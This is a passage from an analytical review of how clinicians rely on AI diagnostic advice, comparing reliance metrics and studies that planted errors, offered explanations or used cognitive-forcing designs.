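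| Switch fraction | 45/60 = 75% | 30/60 = 50% | 100% |
| RAIR | 36/45 = 0.80 | 27/45 = 0.60 | 1 |
| RSR | 6/15 = 0.40 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Correct final decisions | 167 | 164 | 170 |

A is more accurate, while B is better at rejecting wrong advice. The number of films each gets right is

125 + 45 × RAIR + 15 × RSR,

so in this example an improvement in RAIR is worth three times as much as an equal improvement in RSR. The proportions would be different with other software or other readers, and a study that reports only RAIR and RSR doesn't give enough information to work out accuracy.

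Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate overall only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. A and B both fail this test because neither does as well as the software alone. A would pass if she kept her original answer on 10 of the 15 films instead of 6. B would fail even if she rejected all the wrong advice, because she would still get only 167 films right.

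But a hospital might keep radiologists in the process to catch the software's mistakes. The software is wrong on 30 films. B prevents 12 of those mistakes and A prevents 6, but B also rejects correct advice on 18 films, compared with 9 for A. The choice between them also depends on how many of these errors are missed pneumonias and how many are false alarms.

The rate of over-reliance can vary widely depending on how it is calculated. On the traditional view, A over-relies on 24 of the 30 films where the software is wrong, or 80%. If we leave out the films she had already got wrong, she over-relies on 9 of 15, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those 9 by all 60 disagreements, giving 15%. Readers who compare over-reliance across studies need to check the denominator first.

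One measure from the dominance view is a ratio that Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) give its formula in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. It divides the odds that a person abandons a right judgement for wrong advice by the odds that the person keeps a right judgement against wrong advice, with both odds calculated over all cases. For A this is (9/191) / (6/194), or about 1.5, and for B it is about 0.24. A value above 1 means that, when given wrong advice, the person abandons a right judgement more often than they keep it. This happens exactly when RSR is below 0.5, so the ratio adds little to RSR.

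Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve simply because people follow more advice. If A began following the software every time, she would get 170 films right instead of 167, but her RSR would fall from 0.40 to 0. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants' reliance was appropriate slightly more often when the AI explained its advice, but they overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). It therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

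### Guo and colleagues' measure

Guo and colleagues think that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. For example, A makes 33 mistakes when she reads films with advice from software. In 24 of them she ends up agreeing with wrong advice, so by the usual definition her main problem is over-reliance. Yet she would get more films right by following the software every time, which suggests that she relies on it too little.

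Their solution separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. In the example, this is the switch fraction, 75% for A and 50% for B. They then compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses whichever is more likely to be right.

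The comparison uses three scores:

- **The baseline** is the better result of always following the AI and always following the person, here 170.
- **The benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's result.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the best result that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual result, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, but here we give them as numbers of films, which are easier to follow.

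Suppose first that the ideal decision-maker can always tell whether she or the software is right. She follows the software on the 45 films where only it is right and gets 185 films right. A also follows the software on 45 films, so her reliance loss is zero and all 18 films she loses are discrimination loss. B follows it on only 30. Someone who followed it on 30 films and chose them perfectly would get 170 films right, so B loses 15 films by following the software too rarely and another 6 by choosing badly when to follow it.

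No real radiologist can always tell who is right. Suppose instead that the only useful clue is whether a film comes from a portable machine. Of the 60 disagreements, 20 are about portable films, and the reader is right on 12 of those. The software is right on 37 of the other 40. The reader does best by following the software on those 40 and keeping their own reading on the 20 portable films, which gives 174 correct readings in total.

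| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Benchmark | Reader | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is right on every film | 185 | A | 0 | 18 |
| Who is right on every film | 185 | B | 15 | 6 |
| Only whether the film is portable | 174 | A | 1 | 6 |
| Only whether the film is portable | 174 | B | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The size of the losses depends heavily on what we think a reader could have known, but each reader's main problem is the same in both versions. A chooses the wrong films on which to follow the software, and might benefit from learning that it struggles with portable films. B follows the software too rarely, and might need to see how good the software's overall record is.

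The portable films also show how this measure differs from RSR. Someone who follows the best policy will accept wrong advice on 3 ordinary films that she had read correctly. RSR counts these as failures, but on Guo and colleagues' account she relied on the software appropriately, because following it had the better expected result each time. Their account is closer to the philosophers' question of whether someone has good reason to rely on a system, since good reasons sometimes lead to a wrong answer.

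Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions, so making them more sceptical of the AI in general would have barely helped.

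In another experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the human judgements, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people can improve on an AI's decisions.

The method has limits, some of which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where they can settle on a value in between. Discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two. The benchmark is also difficult to estimate when every case is different, because fitting the data too closely gives the ideal decision-maker knowledge that nobody could have had.

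### Who took part in the studies

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and got 729 results, 22 of which met their criteria. Researchers used a two-step design in 20 of these studies. The traditional and appropriateness views each account for 10 studies, and the dominance view for 2.

These studies provide little evidence about clinicians. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online for small payments. Their tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and approving loans. Only three studies involved medical decisions, and in two of those, crowd workers chose drugs for patients. In seven studies, researchers simulated the AI instead of building a working system. The search terms included "appropriate reliance" and "over-reliance", so the review may have missed medical studies that measured the same behaviour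 under other names.

Novices' scores are a poor guide to professionals' scores, because RAIR and RSR depend on which cases people get wrong without the AI. A crowd worker may need the AI's help with an obvious pneumonia, while a radiologist errs mostly on difficult films, where she may also find it harder to tell whether the software is right. Most of the studies also measured reliance over a single session, but a radiologist may use the same software for years, and her reliance on it may change.

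RSR is especially hard to measure when the software is accurate. If the software misreads 5% of films and a radiologist reads half of those correctly, she must read 600 films to produce 15 cases that count toward her RSR. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those shown. Participants who received no explanations had an RSR of about 0.72 and a RAIR of about 0.30, so they usually kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong. They had only two practice reviews to learn how good the AI was. A radiologist who has watched her software read thousands of films correctly has much more reason to switch to its answer than these participants did, and she has had much less practice at catching its mistakes.

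## How do clinicians respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

Unlike most crowd workers, health professionals know enough medicine to catch some of an AI system's mistakes. To test how often they do, researchers give them advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In several recent experiments, physicians and nurses often ended up agreeing with wrong advice. In another, dermatologists mostly ignored correct advice.

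### Physicians and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

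Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Since the flawed group received wrong advice in only half of its cases, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large.

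These results don't show how much of the loss was automation bias, because every physician had access to AI advice. Suppose a physician would miss a blood clot in the lung on her own. Correct advice would lead her to the diagnosis, so she would score lower in the flawed-advice group even if she ignored the wrong suggestion completely. The 14-point loss therefore includes both correct answers that physicians abandoned because of the software and mistakes that good software would have prevented. Only the abandoned answers would be a reason to prefer having no software.

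*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) helps to separate following an AI's wrong suggestion from making the same mistake independently. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions for every consultation, but the physicians saw them only in consultations randomly assigned to AI support. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

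Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore probably have happened anyway. The other 17 points may be over-reliance but could also be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 5.19) includes 1. One reason for the shared mistakes may be that the assistant's only input was the conversation, so if a physician didn't ask about a swollen leg, both lacked that information.

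Physicians also did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the cases were unusually difficult and physicians without it weren't allowed to look anything up. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less

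Few experiments record trust and behaviour for the same piece of advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both for 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated it on three seven-point scales. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and won or lost ten points. The researchers had made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

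Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). One group had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without these, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

Trust ratings averaged about 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, and acceptance fell from 83.5% to 50%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in wrong advice doesn't necessarily mean that people will reject it. That is true, but the gap between trust and behaviour in their data is smaller than this suggests. Accepting recommendations half the time is consistent with giving them middling trust ratings. For one of the three ratings, participants also reported how likely they were to act on the recommendation, so the trust score partly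 measured intended reliance.

More worryingly, the feedback seems to have helped little. The AI was wrong more often than it was right, and participants found this out case by case, but trust declined over the 21 cases in only one of the two sets the researchers used. An early run of good advice doesn't explain the errors either. The first four recommendations were correct, but only 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong one that followed, fewer than the average for wrong recommendations.

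Nurses don't usually make such diagnoses alone, and Choudhury and colleagues didn't set out to test whether they could. The study included only nine physicians, so it can't show whether physicians would do better. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would, since half of the 33 physicians surveyed trusted false AI diagnoses of medical images.

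### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Specialists can make the opposite mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 participants with a background in dermatology, most of them recruited through the German dermatologists' association. Participants marked each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five lesions, which the researchers picked at random.

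The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, although copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 86% of cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 82 times.

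The scoring may exaggerate how strongly the dermatologists resisted the AI's advice. An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved a malignant lesion from 30 to 55 on the AI's advice got no credit. But on average they moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating, so few of them can have given it much weight.

We can't say that the AI misled the nurses more often than it misled the dermatologists, because we don't know the nurses' first opinions. The nurses decided only once, so the 50% includes wrong recommendations that they would have agreed with anyway. If we count the dermatologists in the same way, they finished with a wrong answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong, or 56%. In 543 of those 625 cases, they had been wrong before they saw the advice.

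### Does experience protect clinicians?

The best-known experiment on this question before language models became common was a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

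| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped here, but when the AI was wrong, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. Like the Pakistani trial, this study compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because the two lowest categories for a completed reading, "negative" and "benign", both lead back to routine screening.

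*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine right or wrong advice about chest x-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. All groups were susceptible to wrong advice, whichever label it carried. This makes "automation bias" a slightly misleading name for what such experiments measure. If physicians follow a colleague's bad advice just as readily, they have trouble judging advice in general, and warning them about the dangers of AI wouldn't solve that.

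A later study involving language models, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), asked 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with AI predictions that were right about four times in five. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while the students deferred to it noticeably more. The article describes expertise as a protection against the AI's errors.

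However, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so they rarely had a correct answer that wrong advice could change. AI support raised this figure by 21.5 percentage points, so they did take its advice often enough to benefit. They also deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, as did the students and members of the public in the same research.

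Experience can also make clinicians stick to their own judgement without improving it. The dermatologists with more years in the field trusted and followed the AI less, which protected them when it was wrong. But years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, either before or after the advice. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy, since participants were more confident when they were right. A hospital that lets senior staff override software more freely than junior staff therefore needs to check that the senior staff are better at the task.

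Trainees are least able to judge an AI's help in the cases where they need it most. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students gained most from a chatbot where they were weakest, but couldn't reliably tell when it was helping and when it was misleading them.

### Breast screening in practice

AI support improved breast screening in a large randomised trial, although Dratsch and colleagues' results might suggest that it would make screening worse. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in actual screening and enrolled more than 100,000 women. AI support raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, didn't change.

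Screening with AI found more cancers with unchanged specificity, so it became better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it. If the software had only made radiologists more inclined to recall women for further tests, they would have found more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

The two studies are compatible. The simulated product was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms after its perfect start, and the researchers examined what happened on those 12. A screening trial measures the combined effect of the cases where the software helps and the cases where it misleads, in their real proportions. The trial can have a good result even if radiologists are bad at spotting the software's mistakes, as long as those mistakes are rare.

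Part of the gain may also have come from how mammograms were assigned to radiologists, rather than from how radiologists responded to the software's advice. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the software sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked. The trial shows that this arrangement works as a whole, but not how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark or overlooked a cancer because the software hadn't marked it.

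There is less evidence from real care for language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between the groups either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot usually agreed with what physicians would have done anyway, their notes would look the same however much they relied on it.

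Trials that judge success by patient outcomes are still rare. Of the 140 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues, 26 concerned treatment decisions, and only four of those 26 used patient outcomes to judge success.

### Three radiology departments

Experiments and screening trials show little about what clinicians do when they disagree with a program in everyday work. Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. Hanhart and Zohar recount in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that the tools' outputs regularly differed from the radiologists' readings and came without explanations that could have resolved the disagreements.

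Radiologists in only one of the three departments worked out how the program's output related to their own conclusions, which Lebovitz calls an interrogation practice. Radiologists in the other two either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it without considering it.

The radiologists who questioned the program's output had more ways to check it. They were reading chest CT scans, which consist of many thin slices. When the program marked something they hadn't noticed, they could scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare an earlier scan. A radiologist looking at a single x-ray of a hand could do almost none of this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites similar evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

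Hanhart and Zohar cite Lebovitz's judgement that using AI without engaging with its output is in effect the same as automation. That fits the radiologists who accepted everything. Those who dismissed the output were in effect working without AI, and their patients lost any benefit it could have brought. The two habits need different remedies, although in both cases the radiologist isn't evaluating the software's advice.

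We can't tell from one hospital whether the type of image made the difference, because departments also differ in their staff, workload and the programs they use. But the explanation is plausible, and it matters for the argument that a radiologist may use AI as long as she makes the final decision. If the hospital gives her only one film and a figure of 85%, she is allowed to disagree with the AI but has little information to help her decide whether she should. An earlier x-ray of the same patient might help her more than a course on automation bias.

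### Do clinicians lose skill?

Using AI for months or years might also affect how well clinicians work without it. The evidence that has caused the most alarm comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight them on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

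The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting and searched less well without it. But nobody had randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, or to examinations with or without AI in the later period. If doctors began to use AI for patients they thought likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Heavier workloads after AI was introduced could also have led doctors to rush examinations.

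A later prospective trial found no such fall. In a prospective study, researchers can choose beforehand which doctors, patients and examinations to compare, so the results are less vulnerable to these problems than those of a retrospective study of records. The trial still can't rule out a decline too slow to show up while it ran. Loss of skill is therefore a possibility to monitor, but the two studies don't establish it as an effect of AI.

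Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may just pay less attention when the screen has no highlighting, as a driver used to parking sensors may forget to look behind. Inattentive doctors might recover within a few sessions if somebody pointed out the lapse, whereas doctors who could no longer recognise flat adenomas would need retraining.

Trainees may never learn to work competently without AI. Hanhart and Zohar argue that AI is gradually removing the conditions in which clinicians develop independent competence. Studies that compare experienced doctors before and after they start using AI can't test this, because those doctors trained without it. A hospital could test it by having trainees read some cases without AI throughout their training and comparing their progress with that of earlier trainees.

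How much a loss of skill would matter depends on the clinician's role. If the AI always works and the clinic never has to do without it, some loss might be acceptable, as it was when calculators replaced long division. But if the clinician is there to catch the AI's mistakes, she needs the skill to do that job.

### What changes with better models

Many of these experiments used models that are now well out of date. The physicians in Pakistan and the family physicians in Spain had help from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. This matters less where researchers planted the errors, because those trials test how people respond to a mistake, whichever model it seems to come from. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted errors in three of six recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Among their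 72 AI-trained physicians, those who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so physicians without the cues were still making avoidable mistakes.

The age of the model matters more when clinicians discuss a case with it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated such discussions using 61 published hospital cases. When the simulated clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the true one, GPT-4o became 29.8 percentage points less likely to include it in its own list. Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting was unaffected. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. A physician who told GPT-4o her theory first could easily have had her own mistake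 repeated to her and taken it for a second opinion. With the newer model, she is more likely to get a correction, and the greater danger is then that she ignores it.

Newer models are also right more often. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a recent model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, working on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time.

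If clinicians kept accepting half of wrong recommendations and rejecting 16.5% of correct ones, as participants in the nurse study did, the AI's accuracy would change the balance as follows for every 1,000 recommendations.

| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47.6%, as in the study | 262 | 78 |
| 80% | 100 | 132 |
| 95% | 25 | 156 |

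With the study's AI, over-reliance is more than three times as common as under-reliance. If the AI were right 95% of the time and clinicians behaved the same way, under-reliance would be six times as common as over-reliance. Experiments that plant errors in half of the advice therefore tend to make over-reliance look like the main problem, even if it would be the smaller one in a hospital with a good system.

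Clinicians would probably trust a better system more, and so accept a larger share of both its correct advice and its mistakes. A model that no longer makes obvious errors still makes subtle ones, and a nurse who rejects half of the wrong recommendations in an experiment may catch far fewer when they are all plausible. The harms counted in the two columns are also not equal.

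## Do explanations and changes in design make reliance more appropriate?

Clinicians might catch more of an AI system's mistakes if they could see how it reached its conclusions. In the research that Strong and colleagues reviewed, explainability was the most common proposal for making medical AI safe and accountable, appearing in 24 of the 140 studies. The ethical argument behind it has four steps:

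1. A clinician should act on a system's output only if she has good reason to think it is right for this patient.
2. An explanation shows her what the output is based on, so she can compare it with what she knows about medicine and about the patient.
3. She will then tend to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.
4. Her trust is therefore justified, and whoever supplies the system owes her the explanation.

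Computational reliabilists would reply that a system's track record can justify her trust without any explanation. But step 3 is also a prediction about how clinicians behave that experiments can test.

Some reasons for explaining an output don't depend on that prediction. Strong and colleagues report a concern that opaque AI makes it hard for clinicians to justify a decision or contest an output. A patient whose doctor recommends surgery because of a risk score may want to check whether the score relied on an out-of-date family history. Even if the score is correct, she may reasonably think that anyone proposing to operate on her should tell her why.

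*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews in which clinicians, too, called explanations essential for sustaining trust, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. The interviews show that clinicians want explanations, but people can want explanations that don't help them.

### Biased models with honest explanations

Regulators had called for explanations as a way to reduce the harm from AI errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest x-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with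 predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
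| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, which wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Hanhart and Zohar write in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that the explanations recovered none of the loss. That claim is too strong, because the interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss. But even at the favourable end, clinicians would have lost about four points.

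The result is surprising because these errors should have been easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Hanhart and Zohar add that two thirds of the participants didn't know a model could be biased in this way. A clinician might have noticed that the model was using bone density without realising that this was a reason to ignore its prediction. If so, a short lesson on how models go wrong might have made the same explanations more useful.

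### Does an explanation help people check, or persuade them?

Other experiments with images had mixed results for average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased 116 clinicians' trust in the AI and in their own diagnoses but didn't make the diagnoses more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that explanations improved average accuracy over AI predictions alone among 76 dermatologists, of whom 34 got better but 20 got worse. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second gain wasn't significant.

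An improvement in accuracy doesn't establish step 3 either. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that visual explanations of correct advice made physicians from other specialties more accurate and made them rate the advice more highly. Specialists gained little. Because the advice was correct, the non-specialists would have become more accurate whether they used the explanations to check it or were simply persuaded by them.

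The skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues included wrong advice, so they could test whether explanations helped people judge the AI's advice or just made them defer to it. Participants saw either a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's explanation in plain words, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Every type of explanation made non-experts more accurate, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that this was largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations were especially persuasive. Physicians resisted wrong advice better, but Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that they too became particularly deferential when they saw a language model's explanation before forming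 their own view.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors.

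| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who agreed when both diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 80.0% for the first on the list |

Radiologists agreed with these wrong diagnoses about as often whether or not they saw the reasoning, which counts against that conclusion. GPT-4 was also right in one more of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it wasn't significant when they kept only the cases in which the three kinds of output were all right or all wrong.

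The result for the ranked list is more striking, because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four.

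### Citations that seem to support the answer

A physician can check a citation more directly than a heat map. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but how they treated CORA's advice varied greatly with how they judged the sources.

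| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive citations, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

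The physicians also had good reason to pay attention to the sources. In the disagreements counted above, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a source seemed to support it. Hiding the citations might have preserved some of the 15 right answers that physicians gave up in the other 23 cases, but it could also have prevented many of the 93 corrections. However, physicians seem to have treated a lack of support as stronger evidence against CORA than it was. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in the right-hand column, and physicians kept their wrong answer in 33 of those 50.

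These results fit the summary in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which says almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

### Telling users about a system's limits

Another approach is to explain the system's weaknesses before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 members of the British public. Participants looked at 15 skin lesions, each with an AI melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that mattered most. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

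Only this warning about limitations affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures. The warning had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. The set of lesions people saw mattered more than anything they had learned beforehand.

Participants' trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but they weren't told which predictions were correct. Calibration might still improve with feedback, such as the biopsy results a radiologist later sees. The study also measured only ratings of trust, so it can't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following bad advice.

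### Designs that make people think first

Explanations may fail because people can accept an answer without examining the reasons for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Raees and Papangelis describe how people weigh the effort of checking against the value of getting the right answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) therefore distinguishes remedies that help people understand the system from those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves.

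Cognitive forcing, which belongs to the latter kind, usually requires people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice. A radiologist would have to record a film as normal or abnormal before the software outlined a patch and displayed "85%". By then she would have looked at the film herself, and she would have to resolve any disagreement with the software.

Such designs are less pleasant to use. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that they help only by sacrificing some usability, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that when an AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preference could easily pick the version that protects patients least.

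A second opinion gives the radiologist a different reason to stop and think. If another reader or program disagrees with the software, she knows that at least one of them is mistaken. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Two programs trained on the same films may miss the same faint patch, and their agreement would make her more confident in the error.

Raees and Papangelis sorted interventions and conditions in their 22 experiments by their effect on appropriate reliance.

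| Effect | Studies | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 7 | Cognitive forcing, second opinions, greater cognitive effort, explanations in the form of a deduction |
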